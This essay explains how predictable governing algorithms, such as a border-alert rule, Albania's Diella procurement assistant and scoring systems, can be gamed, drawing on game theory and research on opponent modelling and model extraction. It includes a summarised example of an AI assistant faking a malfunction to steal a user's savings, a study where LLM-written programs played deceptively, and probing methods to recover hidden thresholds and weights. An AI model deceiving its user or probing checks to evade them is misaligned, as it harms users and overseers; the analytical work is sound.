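# How a predictable governing algorithm can be manipulated by other states and actors

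## Governing algorithms and what it means to predict one

A governing algorithm is an automated rule that makes decisions with force over other people, such as an award, an alert, a sanction or a ruling. Some of these rules fit on one line, such as a speed camera's rule to fine any car above a set speed. Others are machine-learning models with billions of internal numbers, from which nobody can read a rule. Governments have long wanted such systems. The US Treasury's financial crimes office has run an AI system against money laundering since 1995, and tax agencies have spent decades trying to automate their more mechanical work.

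Anyone who knows how a governing algorithm makes decisions can look for an input that yields the decision they want, then produce that input. The *input* is everything the algorithm receives before it decides, such as a count, a form, a satellite image or a pile of bids. The *policy* is the full mapping from every input the algorithm may receive to the decision it then makes, including inputs it has never received. An *adversary* is a state, firm, group or person who wants a decision that the algorithm's owner would not want it to make. The term is morally neutral, so it includes someone trying to get off an unjust blacklist. An algorithm is *predictable* to an outsider who knows its policy well enough to foresee its decision for a given input, or at least the odds of each decision.

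### The ten-incident rule

In a fictional case, State A and State B share a disputed border. State A's software counts border incidents and raises State A's forces to high alert when it counts ten or more in a week. No officer signs the order, and State B knows how the whole system works.

Ten incidents is a *trigger*, a condition that sets off a fixed response as soon as the inputs meet it. The policy is also *deterministic*: the same count always gives the same decision. Write *x* for the input, here the weekly count, and *f* for the policy, so that *f*(*x*) is "high alert" when *x* is ten or more and "normal readiness" when it is nine or fewer. State B attaches some value *v* to each of the two decisions. It also faces a *manipulation cost*, *c*(*x*), which is whatever it must spend or risk to bring the count to *x*. That cost is zero for the count that would have come about anyway. State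 B then picks the *x* that makes

*v*(*f*(*x*)) − *c*(*x*)

as large as possible. Most of what follows from predictability is a variation on this one line.

Suppose an ordinary week brings six incidents, and State B wants State A on high alert, perhaps to wear out State A's troops or to make it look like the aggressor. State B gains 10 units from the alert and loses 2 for each extra incident it stages. Because the rule triggers the alert at exactly ten incidents, State B can work out that it needs four more. It would lose 8 units by staging them and gain 10, so it stages them. If it lost 3 units per incident, the total loss would be 12, and it would leave the border alone. In neither case would it stage a fifth, because eleven incidents produce the same alert as ten and State B would lose more.

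State B can use the same arithmetic to avoid an alert. Suppose it has planned twelve incursions for one week, each worth 2 to it, and avoiding an alert is worth 10. If it cancels three, it gives up 6 but gains 10 by avoiding the alert, so it comes out 4 ahead and still carries out nine incursions.

An adversary may want to provoke a response or suppress one, and State A can't protect itself against both by changing its alert threshold. With a threshold of thirteen, provoking an alert from a base of six would take seven extra incidents at a cost of 14, which is more than the alert is worth. But State B could then carry out all twelve of its planned incursions without triggering an alert.

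State B can manipulate State A's algorithm through real actions, false inputs or misleading lessons. It can take real actions by sending patrols across the line or holding them back, and State A's count will still be accurate. It can supply false inputs, such as invented reports or tampered sensor readings, so that the counter reaches ten in a week with only six incidents. Better sensors help against false inputs but not against real actions. Misleading lessons work only on an algorithm that learns. If State A's software reset its threshold every few months based on recent traffic, State B could stage harmless incidents through a quiet spring until twelve a week looked normal. The first two methods let State B choose the input *x* without changing the algorithm *f*, while the third changes *f* so that State B can benefit later. The ten-incident rule as stated doesn't learn, so no one can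 manipulate it with misleading lessons.

### Three degrees of knowledge

"State B knows this" covers several quite different situations.

In the simplest case, State A has published the rule, or someone has leaked it. State B then knows *f* and can do the calculations above on paper.

State B may instead know only the odds. A *randomised policy* fixes the odds of each decision for a given input and then draws the decision by chance. Suppose State A's software raises the alert in only half of the weeks with ten or more incidents. Even if State B knows this, it cannot know whether ten incidents next week will trigger the alert. In the formula, the value of the decision to State B becomes an average of 5, half of the original 10. This is less than the 8 that State B loses by causing the four extra incidents, so the provocation is no longer worthwhile. However, randomising also leaves State A's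 forces at normal readiness in half of the weeks when the danger is genuine.

Most real adversaries know less than either of these, because they have only a record of the algorithm's past behaviour. Suppose State B has seen alerts in weeks with fifteen and twelve incidents, and no alert in a week with seven. If there is a single fixed threshold, it could be anything from eight to twelve. To be sure of an alert, State B must now stage six extra incidents to reach twelve, at a cost of 12, which is more than the alert is worth. To be sure of avoiding an alert, it must stay at seven, even though nine would not have triggered one. Not knowing the threshold therefore acts like a higher manipulation cost. Past decisions also don't show how the algorithm handles situations that have not come up. If the software contains a special rule for election weeks, for example, the record will not reveal it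 until an election takes place.

An adversary that knows the policy can still mispredict the output if it misjudges the input. State B might know the ten-incident rule and still set off an alert by accident, because State A's sensors picked up two smuggling runs that State B did not know about.

### How much governing is automated

State A's software leaves less to officials than most government software does. Software can *advise*, giving its output to a person who then decides. It can *decide*, so that its output is the decision and officials carry it out. It can also *execute* the decision itself, for example by stopping a payment, shutting a gate or sending an alert order. A program that summarises filings for a judge advises. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, decided and to a large extent executed. It calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, and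 demands went out, in many cases without an official checking the calculation.

Strictly, only software that decides or executes is a governing algorithm, but software that advises can also determine decisions in practice. If an official follows its advice 95 times in 100, an adversary who can predict the advice can predict the decision 95% of the time. The official does little more than make a deterministic policy slightly random. The US Department of Homeland Security ran a screening program called ATLAS over more than 16.5 million records of naturalised Americans, and it flagged about 124,000 for officers to review. The program only advised on the flagged records, but it in effect decided the other 99%, because it did not send them to an officer. Someone who wants to escape attention therefore only needs to avoid being flagged.

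Far more government software today advises and sorts than decides, and what governments announce can differ greatly from what they put into practice. The best-known example is Diella, a digital avatar of a woman in traditional costume, whom Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented on 11 September 2025 as the member of his new cabinet responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and works. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a note by the law firm Akin, describes the job as assessing each submission independently and objectively, and quotes Rama's promise of "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption." Software that did this would be a governing algorithm in the full sense, and every bidder would have a motive to study it. The same note points out that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens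 over 18, which is why observers took the appointment as symbolic.

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find documents on e-Albania, the state's online services platform. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Fourteen months after the announcement, its work on tenders had yet to begin. On 17 November 2026, Rama introduced a new model of centralised purchasing and said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system, according to the transcript in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He said Diella "is preparing" to offer algorithmic solutions for every stage, from technical specifications and price ceilings to the evaluation of bids.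 According to the government's summary, technology will support each step, but people will still make the decisions. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reported the same day that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

The timetable is unclear. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year, but in an October 2026 headline, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, the minister promises a start within the autumn. Rama's wording in mid-November fits the slower schedule better. For now, bidders have no tender-judging policy to predict.

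Diella could affect decisions even in the advisory role that the government describes. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, argued that the software would inevitably sort, prioritise and frame the information on which officials act, and so make countless "micro-decisions" out of politicians' sight. Rama's plan suggests where these might occur. Diella would fill a virtual file for each business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. A wrong entry in any of those registers could then skew Diella's advice.

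### What the agency's troubles add

Three months after the announcement, Tirana Times (2025) reported that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had accused AKSHI's director and deputy director of working with criminal intermediaries to control tenders. The case has since grown to 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that officials and businessmen chose the winners in advance and inflated the prices, and that rivals faced threats and violence until they withdrew their complaints. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court later overturned part of the seizure.

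None of these allegations has been proven. As of August 2026, prosecutors had indicted none of the accused, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In early November, the former director was still under investigation but had to report to the police twice a month instead of being held under house arrest, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. The headline of Pérez's article overstates the case by linking the AI minister to the tender plot, since IntelliNews reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

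The allegations are still instructive because they describe ways to beat a procurement system that an incorruptible evaluator would not stop. If a firm frightens its rivals out of bidding, an algorithm that scores the remaining bids impartially will award it the contract, and the firm needs to know very little about the algorithm's policy to count on that. In the basic model, the firm has changed *x* through real actions. Officials who settle the winner beforehand, for example by writing a specification that only one firm can meet, have changed *f* from the inside. The model leaves this out, and an adversary who can do it does not need to predict anything.

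### What software changes

Human officials are partly predictable too. A customs officer works from a checklist, a judge follows precedent, and a general has a doctrine that foreign staff colleges study. Much of this predictability is deliberate, since citizens can't easily plan their lives if they can't foresee officials' decisions. Smugglers exploited predictable officials long before border checks were automated, for example by learning which post was lax on Sunday nights.

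An adversary can copy software, which they can't do with a customs officer's judgement. A stolen or leaked program runs just as well on the adversary's computer. Even if a machine-learning model is too complex to understand, anyone with a copy can give it an input and see the output.

An adversary can also query software repeatedly. Suppose State A's threshold is between 1 and 1,000 and State B has a copy of the program. State B could find the exact number in ten tests by trying the middle of the remaining range each time, without State A knowing. A human officer asked ten such hypothetical questions by the same stranger would probably tell someone. Testing the live system is slower and riskier, since each test of State A's alert rule takes a week and requires actual incidents.

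A lax officer weakens only one post, but if a border agency installs identical software at every post, an input that fools it at one will fool it at all of them until the agency changes the program. Identical software is also faster to correct. Once somebody has noticed the problem, a corrected program can reach every post overnight, while retraining a thousand officers takes years.

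## When being predictable hurts and when it helps

Outsiders can copy and test software, so they will often know what it will do. Whether this hurts the software's owner depends on what the outsiders want and what they can do with the prediction. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has small worked examples of predictability hurting and helping.

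### Guarding two sites

A defender has one patrol and two sites, a fuel depot worth 6 and a bridge worth 3. Each night the patrol guards one site and an attacker strikes one. The attacker gains nothing at the guarded site and the full value at the unguarded one. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is *zero-sum*.

Suppose the defender's software sends the patrol to the depot every night. Once the attacker knows this, its *best response* (the action that gives a player the most, given what the other player does) is to strike the bridge, and the defender loses 3 a night. Sending the patrol to the bridge every night would be worse, because the attacker would then strike the depot and the defender would lose 6.

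A randomised policy does better. Let *p* be the probability that the patrol guards the depot. An attack on the depot succeeds only when the patrol is at the bridge, so it costs the defender 6(1 − *p*) on average. An attack on the bridge costs 3*p*. An attacker who knows *p* will pick whichever is larger. Raising *p* shrinks one and increases the other, so the defender does best by making them equal:

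6(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3.

Either attack then causes an average loss of 2. The defender could publish these odds without increasing that loss, because an attacker who knows them still finds both sites equally attractive. Security agencies have used this principle to schedule patrols.

No policy can reduce the defender's expected loss below 2 against a competent attacker. If the attacker strikes the depot with probability 1/3 and the bridge with probability 2/3, the defender loses on average 3 × 2/3 = 2 by guarding the depot and 6 × 1/3 = 2 by guarding the bridge. An expected loss of 2 is therefore the best result that either side can guarantee.

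John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two guarantees coincide in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write *σ* for the defender's odds, *τ* for the attacker's odds, and *L*(*σ*, *τ*) for the defender's average loss. His *minimax theorem*, which Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, sets out in terms of gains, is then

min over *σ* of [max over *τ* of *L*(*σ*, *τ*)] = max over *τ* of [min over *σ* of *L*(*σ*, *τ*)].

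On the left, the defender picks its odds first and the attacker responds to them. On the right, the attacker goes first. Both sides equal the *value* of the game, here 2, which is a natural baseline for measuring the harm of being known. The *exploitability* of a policy is how far its result against an opponent who knows it falls short of the best guaranteed result. In the guarding game, that is the loss against an informed attacker minus 2.

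| Where the patrol goes | Average loss if the attacker strikes the depot | Average loss if the attacker strikes the bridge | Loss against an informed attacker | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the depot | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Always the bridge | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Depot with probability 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Depot with probability 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A defender who tosses a fair coin to decide where to send the patrol does no better than one who always keeps it at the depot. Randomizing therefore helps only if the probabilities are chosen to fit the stakes.

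The defender must also keep the result of the draw secret. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by picking each move with probability 1/3. Knowing those odds doesn't help an opponent, but one who can predict the robot's random numbers wins every round. In the guarding game, an attacker who knows each night's draw always strikes the unguarded site, taking 3 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3, an average of 4. An attacker can exploit a regular rota of two nights at the depot and one at the bridge in the same way. A defender who can't keep the draw secret should leave the patrol at the depot every night, which limits the loss to 3.

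### Gaining from a visible commitment

Few disputes between states are zero-sum, since war usually hurts both sides. When two players share some interests, one may gain if the other can predict its move. Conitzer shows this with a small abstract game whose payoffs also fit a border dispute. State A can keep its artillery at the border or pull it back, and State B has the same choice with its troops. Each cell gives State A's payoff first.

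| | State B keeps its troops forward (L) | State B pulls back (R) |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps its artillery forward (U)** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **State A pulls back (D)** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

State B gets 1 point if it matches State A and 0 if it doesn't. State A gets 1 point for keeping its artillery forward and another 2 if State B's troops leave.

If both states choose at the same time, State A keeps its artillery forward, because that is worth 1 more to it whatever State B does. State B can work this out, so it keeps its troops forward too, and State A gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both pulled back. But State B has no reason to believe a mere promise to withdraw, because State A would gain by breaking it.

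State A needs a *commitment*, a binding policy that others can see before they act. The player who commits first is the *leader*, and the player who observes and then responds is the *follower*. If State A visibly binds itself to pulling back, State B's best response is to pull back too, so State A gets 2 instead of 1 by becoming predictable.

State A can do better still by committing to a random choice, such as keeping the artillery forward with probability 0.49 and pulling back with probability 0.51. State B still does slightly better by pulling back, so State A gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. At exactly even odds, State B is indifferent. State A then gets 2.5 if State B pulls back but only 0.5 if State B keeps its troops forward, so a careful leader would stop just short of even odds. State B loses from this arrangement, as its average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.5. State A must also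 hide the result of the draw until State B has moved. If State B saw the result first, it would match State A's move each time, and State A would average about 1.5.

The usual benchmark for simultaneous play is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that in two-player games, a leader who can commit to any odds does at least as well as in equilibrium play. To see why, suppose the leader commits to its own policy from the Nash equilibrium it likes best. Everything the follower might do in that equilibrium is still a best response, so if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff, and it can look for a better commitment. Often the leader can also settle the tie itself by shifting its odds slightly, as State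 A does with 0.49.

In some games no small shift will break the tie. The leader's payoff can then fall anywhere within a range, but von Stengel and Zamir showed that this range is at least as favourable as the range of equilibrium payoffs. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, added that if such ties don't arise and the leader's best commitment is deterministic, it is already part of a Nash equilibrium. So in these games, a best commitment that beats every equilibrium must be randomised.

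The guarantee has conditions that a government could easily fail to meet. The leader must be unable to back out, and the follower must see the policy and respond in its own best interest. The leader must also be free to randomise, because a player who announces "rock" in rock-paper-scissors will lose to paper. The leader has to know the follower's payoffs well enough to choose its odds, and a follower who fakes its preferences can cancel the whole advantage, according to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023). Finally, there must be only two players, which may be nearly true of a border dispute but not of a tender with thirty bidders. Most of the conclusions in von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) fail with three or more players.

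### Schelling's case for binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling made self-binding central to the study of conflict in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote his paradox that a player's ability to constrain an opponent "may depend on the power to bind oneself." The artillery game is an example involving a promise, but Schelling's argument applies equally to threats.

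Suppose State B could seize a disputed valley. If State A lets it, State A loses 4 and State B gains 4. If State A fights, State A loses 6 and State B loses 5. Once State B has seized the valley, State A would rather concede than fight, and since State B knows this, it attacks. Now suppose State A can bind itself in advance to fight. State B would lose 5 by attacking, so it doesn't attack, and State A loses nothing. State A does better by giving up the option to concede, even though it would prefer that option after an attack.

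In both examples, a player binds itself to a move that it won't want to make later. This works only if the other player believes that the first can no longer change its mind. If State B never hears of the commitment, or thinks it is a bluff, it attacks and the two states go to war.

Software that executes its own decisions could serve as a binding device of this kind, because no officer has to sign the order and so none can lose their nerve. Software that only advises doesn't bind anyone. Even software that executes its own decisions is a weak commitment if the government can switch it off overnight, since an adversary who knows this will consider what the government would want to do at the time.

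### When checking costs money

In the games above, the follower sees the leader's policy without effort, but reading real software takes time and skill. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to run the other's program and see what it will do.

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a firm called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. Honest management would earn $50,000, which the two would split evenly. But Bobble could also have the AI fake a malfunction and steal all $150,000. Alice expects this and declines the offer, so neither side gains. Bobble then shares the relevant code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in isolation and find out whether the AI will steal.

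Alice's ability to check helps both her and Bobble, though it doesn't make Bobble perfectly honest. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would stop paying for checks, and Bobble would then be tempted to cheat. In the equilibrium where they cooperate, Bobble cheats with probability 7%, while Alice checks with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas neither gains anything when Alice can't check.

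Whether checking helps, and whom it helps, depends on the game. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that in zero-sum games only the player who does the checking can benefit. In one commitment game, only the player being checked benefits, and the checker would prefer not to have the ability. When cooperation depends on the checked player's privacy, the ability to check can harm both players.

Knowing only the odds is harmless in the guarding game but can be useless for building trust. In a similar investment game from Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, Alice gains 20 if a robot is honest and loses 100 if it steals, and she can pay to learn only the probability that it will be honest. If the robot is honest 99% of the time, she will still invest. Its owner, Bob, can therefore lower the figure to about 83%, where her average profit is zero. She then can't recover what she paid to check, so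 she doesn't check, and the only equilibrium is again the one where she doesn't invest.

Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice can also trust the robot partially, with smaller gains and losses. If the robot's honesty fell below about 88%, she would switch from full to partial trust. That would cost Bob money, so he has a reason to keep the robot's honesty above that level. As long as checking is cheap, both can profit.

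### Programs that read each other

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard test of what happens when both sides can read each other. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, so two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 1 each.

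In another version of the game, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, formalised it with a short program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. The players cooperate without a contract, a court or repeated play.

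Tennenholtz also proved the much broader result that any outcome the players' policies could produce is the result of some program equilibrium, as long as it gives each player at least their floor. A player's floor is the payoff that the others can hold it down to if they all try, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The programs carry out the agreed plan if all their texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to its floor.

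Programs that can read each other's code also have many bad equilibria. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. Two matching programs can also be in equilibrium when one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only half the time, which gives them average payoffs of 1 and 2.5 respectively. Readable code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on an equilibrium, and one may have more influence over that choice than the other.

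The matching rule is also fragile, since one extra space in the code turns cooperation into defection. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibria that rely on it "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts. These programs treat opponents that behave alike the same way, even if their code differs.

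In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for repeated games in which the players could see each other's code. Some programs cooperated, some simply maximised their own payoff, and others were deceptive, so letting an opponent read the code did not guarantee honest play.

### Institutions that open their books

Reading each other's rules may make two institutions less cooperative. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) bases this warning on a study of programs that try to prove mathematically what their opponent will do. Each program searches through all possible proofs up to a set length. One design, called CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Another, called DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

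If the programs can search through long enough proofs, two wary programs cooperate with each other and two trusting ones defect. Most people would expect the opposite. When Critch and colleagues put the wary pair to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If there is a short enough proof that both wary programs will cooperate, both will find it and cooperate, which makes the proven statement true. Roughly, Löb's theorem is that if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, then one can prove the statement itself. Critch had earlier established a version for programs with limited search. It follows that the proof exists, so the wary programs find it and cooperate. By the same reasoning, the trusting programs find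 a proof that both of them will defect, so they defect.

The outcome depends on the length of the proofs the programs can search. Against an opponent that always defects, a trusting program limited to proofs of ten characters will cooperate, because no proof that short can show that the opponent will defect. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues see a parallel with human institutions. Two organisations may get along mainly because neither understands the other well, though each would turn hostile if it could confidently predict hostility from the other. If they reveal their inner workings to each other, that prediction can become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to become transparent, on purpose or not, to switch first from trusting rules to wary ones, under which they cooperate only once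 they know the other side will. Two such institutions could inspect each other and sign a joint statement that they will cooperate. The statement would have no legal force, but it could be enough to trigger cooperation under both sides' rules.

The theorems cover programs that reason by formal proof, and nobody has tested whether they extend by analogy to ministries and armies. They don't apply to the ten-incident rule, which doesn't reason about State B. They would be more relevant if two states each ran alert software that modelled the other's. People can also read a policy and still fail to predict its decisions. In the survey, nearly everyone in the audience guessed wrong despite having the full rules of both programs.

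### Reassuring a rival

Patell and Guest apply the logic of commitment to powerful AI, which the United States may develop well before its rivals do. Other governments might fear that the United States would then threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call *trampling*, and might start a war to prevent this while they still could. Patell and Guest doubt that such dominance is achievable, but the fear alone could be dangerous. The United States would therefore gain by convincing its rivals that it would not trample them even if it could.

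As in the artillery game, the difficulty is that the United States could break its word once its rivals have held back and it has its advantage. Spending money up front to show goodwill doesn't help, because an aggressive government would gladly spend as much to avoid a war until it was ready. Public pledges are better, since breaking them damages a government's reputation, but a state that dominant might no longer care what others think. New leaders could also have different aims.

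Patell and Guest think it more promising for the United States to place assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its commitment and get back if it kept it. They also consider building AI systems that can't help with trampling or would refuse to. But developers don't yet know how to make refusals fully reliable, and rivals would need to be confident that no secret systems existed.

The case for trying restraint rests on rivals' uncertainty about whether the United States would trample them. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if it were trampled and 10 by fighting a preventive war. It would prefer war if it put the chance of being trampled above 10%. Measures that reduced its estimate from 15% to 8% would therefore keep the peace, even though the rival would still have serious doubts. Patell and Guest support their argument with formal models and precedent from the Cold War, when the United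 States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. They present restraint as an option worth weighing against others, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

Their proposal would make only one part of American policy predictable. A government could make a public commitment about whether it would ever attack first and still keep its patrol routes secret.

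### What makes predictability a weakness

Predictability hurts the algorithm's owner when someone with opposed interests can foresee the actual decision and make use of the forecast.

The guarding game differs from the artillery game in that its players have opposed interests. The attacker uses its knowledge of the patrol to gain what the defender loses, while State B uses its knowledge of State A's commitment to choose a move that suits them both. Most real relationships mix shared and opposed interests, and so does the artillery game. State B gets its full payoff of 1 when State A commits to pulling back, but only about half that when State A commits to nearly even odds.

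An adversary gains much more from foreseeing the decision than from knowing its odds. Publishing odds of 2/3 does the defender no harm, but if the result of the draw leaks, the defender's average loss doubles. An adversary can still exploit poorly chosen odds, as the coin toss shows. Likewise, an alert rule that responds only half the time deters a State B that values the alert at 10, but not one that values it at 20.

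With most governing algorithms, an actor who can predict a decision benefits only by changing an input, and only if doing so takes less than the decision is worth. The age at which a state pension begins is public, but nobody can use that knowledge to get one early without forging a birth certificate. The attacker in the guarding game is a partial exception, because it can benefit without influencing where the patrol goes, as long as it learns where the patrol will be before choosing a target.

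The ten-incident rule is therefore a weakness when State B wants an alert, because State B knows how many incidents to stage. When State B would rather avoid an alert, it cancels some of its incursions because it can foresee State A's response. The rule then works as a commitment, and State A benefits from State B knowing it. State A can't publish the rule for only those weeks.

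## How an adversary learns what the algorithm will do

State B can't stage the right number of incidents until it knows the number. If State A hasn't published its rule, State B can study past decisions, probe the live system, train a model to imitate it, or get hold of the software itself. Each method usually costs more than the one before, although some software is free to download.

### Published rules and past decisions

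Governments publish many of their rules because people have to follow them. They often state in tender notices how much price will count against quality, and they set out in tax codes the income at which a higher rate begins. But a published rule is seldom the whole policy. If State A published the ten-incident rule, State B still wouldn't know whether three men crossing together count as one incident or three, or when the week starts. The start of the week could matter as much as the threshold. If the count resets at the end of each Sunday, State B could stage nine incidents on Sunday and nine more on Monday without setting off an alert, provided both weeks were otherwise quiet.

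An adversary can fill such gaps from a record of past decisions, which takes little more than waiting. Two Norwegian day traders, for example, worked out how a broker's trading robot adjusted its prices by watching how it responded to small trades. But if a typical week has about six incidents, State B could watch for years without seeing a week with nine or ten, which it would need to see to find the threshold.

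### Learning an opponent from play

Repeated games offer a cleaner measure of how much past moves reveal. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a program built around a language model on three small games. Leduc Hold'em is poker with a six-card deck, and Liar's Dice is a game of bluffing about hidden dice. In Goofspiel, players bid for prizes worth 1 to 5 points with cards numbered 1 to 5, using each card once. Each game had six opponents with set styles, such as a poker player who rarely folds, and the program played each opponent 60 times.

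SAGE starts with a policy close to a Nash equilibrium, so no opponent can exploit it by much. After each game, it updates the probability that its opponent is using each of the six styles, giving 85% of the weight to the whole record and 15% to the last ten games. It departs from the equilibrium policy when those probabilities suggest a mistake it can exploit.

One Goofspiel opponent always bids the value of the prize. A player who notices this can bid one more than the prize when it is worth 1 to 4 points, and bid the 1 when it is worth 5. This wins by 10 points to 5 every time. SAGE made steady gains against this opponent, while the equilibrium policy on its own gained only modestly and a plain language model lost heavily.

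In Goofspiel, SAGE identified all six styles within ten games. Across the three kinds of game, its estimates usually settled within fifteen games, though not always on the right style. The table gives average winnings per game against the six opponents.

| Game | Plain language model | Equilibrium policy alone | SAGE | What SAGE loses without its estimate of the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc Hold'em | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.14 | 0.13 |
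| Liar's Dice | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Goofspiel | 1.44 | 1.08 | 2.74 | 0.97 |

SAGE won 46% more than the plain model in poker, 128% more in Liar's Dice and 90% more in Goofspiel. Knowing the opponent accounted for much of the gain only in Goofspiel. In the other two games, the equilibrium policy SAGE started from contributed more.

In poker, SAGE misclassified a player who bets wildly as merely loose and aggressive, but it still won because both types bet too much. In Liar's Dice, it consistently misclassified a cautious player as random and earned less as a result. When Chen and colleagues had opponents change style after 20 of 40 games, SAGE won 298 points in total in Goofspiel, compared with 107 for the equilibrium policy. In Liar's Dice, the equilibrium policy did better, with 42 points to SAGE's 34.

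Each of these opponents matched a style on SAGE's list, an advantage a foreign ministry would not have. When SAGE played ten other game-playing programs, it broke even or better against eight in Liar's Dice and eight in Goofspiel, but only five in poker. Its worst result was in poker, where it lost almost 3 chips a game to a language model that had the equilibrium policy as guidance. SAGE classed that model as a wild bettor. It may have lost because it misread the model, but 60 hands are few enough for luck to matter.

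An adversary can also predict the algorithm without a list of types. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that draws a diagram of what an opponent's decisions seem to depend on. The diagram starts with an arrow from each fact the program can observe to the opponent's action. After each move, a language model suggests a belief that might have led the opponent from those facts to that action. The program adds this belief to the diagram and keeps only the beliefs that recur most often. It predicts the next move by following the diagram from facts to beliefs to action. Cao and colleagues found that this beat other methods based on language models. The beliefs are still guesses, and a wrong one can fit every past decision.

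### Probing

An adversary who can choose the inputs learns much faster than one who has to wait for them. Suppose an algorithm returns "yes" for any number at or above a hidden threshold from 1 to 1,024. The adversary can try 512 first and then keep halving the remaining range, as with the copied alert program. This finds the threshold in ten probes, because halving 1,024 possibilities ten times leaves one. Doubling the range adds only one probe, so finding a threshold anywhere up to a million takes about twenty.

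On average, half of those ten probes produce a yes. If a yes means a military alert, State B may want fewer of them. It could set off only one by trying 1, then 2, then 3, but this could take 1,023 probes. If it can tolerate two alerts, it needs at most 45 probes. It starts at 45 and goes up in steps that shrink by one each time (45, 89, 132). After the first alert, it returns to the last number that didn't set one off and counts up from there one at a time. An owner who penalizes the adversary for every alert therefore slows probing a great deal without hiding anything.

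Randomised policies also slow the adversary's learning. Suppose the algorithm responds to only half of the inputs above its threshold. A response still shows that the input was high enough, but the lack of one could mean either that the input was too low or that the algorithm randomly ignored it. The adversary would have to try the same input ten times without a response to reduce the chance of wrongly concluding that it was too low to about one in a thousand. Finding the threshold could then take up to 100 probes, or nearly two years if the input is a weekly count.

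Some algorithms reveal much more than yes or no. Imagine a procurement website that shows bidders a provisional score before they submit, using a hidden rule:

score = 20 + 5 × (years of guarantee) + 2 × (local jobs) − 3 × (price in millions)

A bidder who enters zero for everything gets a score of 20, which is the constant. Entering one year of guarantee and zeros elsewhere gives 25, so each year adds 5 points. Two more trial bids give 22 and 17, which reveal the other two weights. After these four queries, the bidder can calculate the score of any bid.

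In general, a linear rule with *n* weights has the form

*s*(*x*) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

A linear scoring formula with *n* inputs has *n* + 1 unknown numbers, and each query gives one equation. If the website rejects bids containing zeros, any *n* + 1 bids will work, as long as no answer can be worked out from the others. Tramèr and colleagues used this method on commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Many of these services returned a probability *p* with each answer. In logistic regression, a common type of model, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is a linear score, so *n* + 1 queries again reveal all the unknown numbers.

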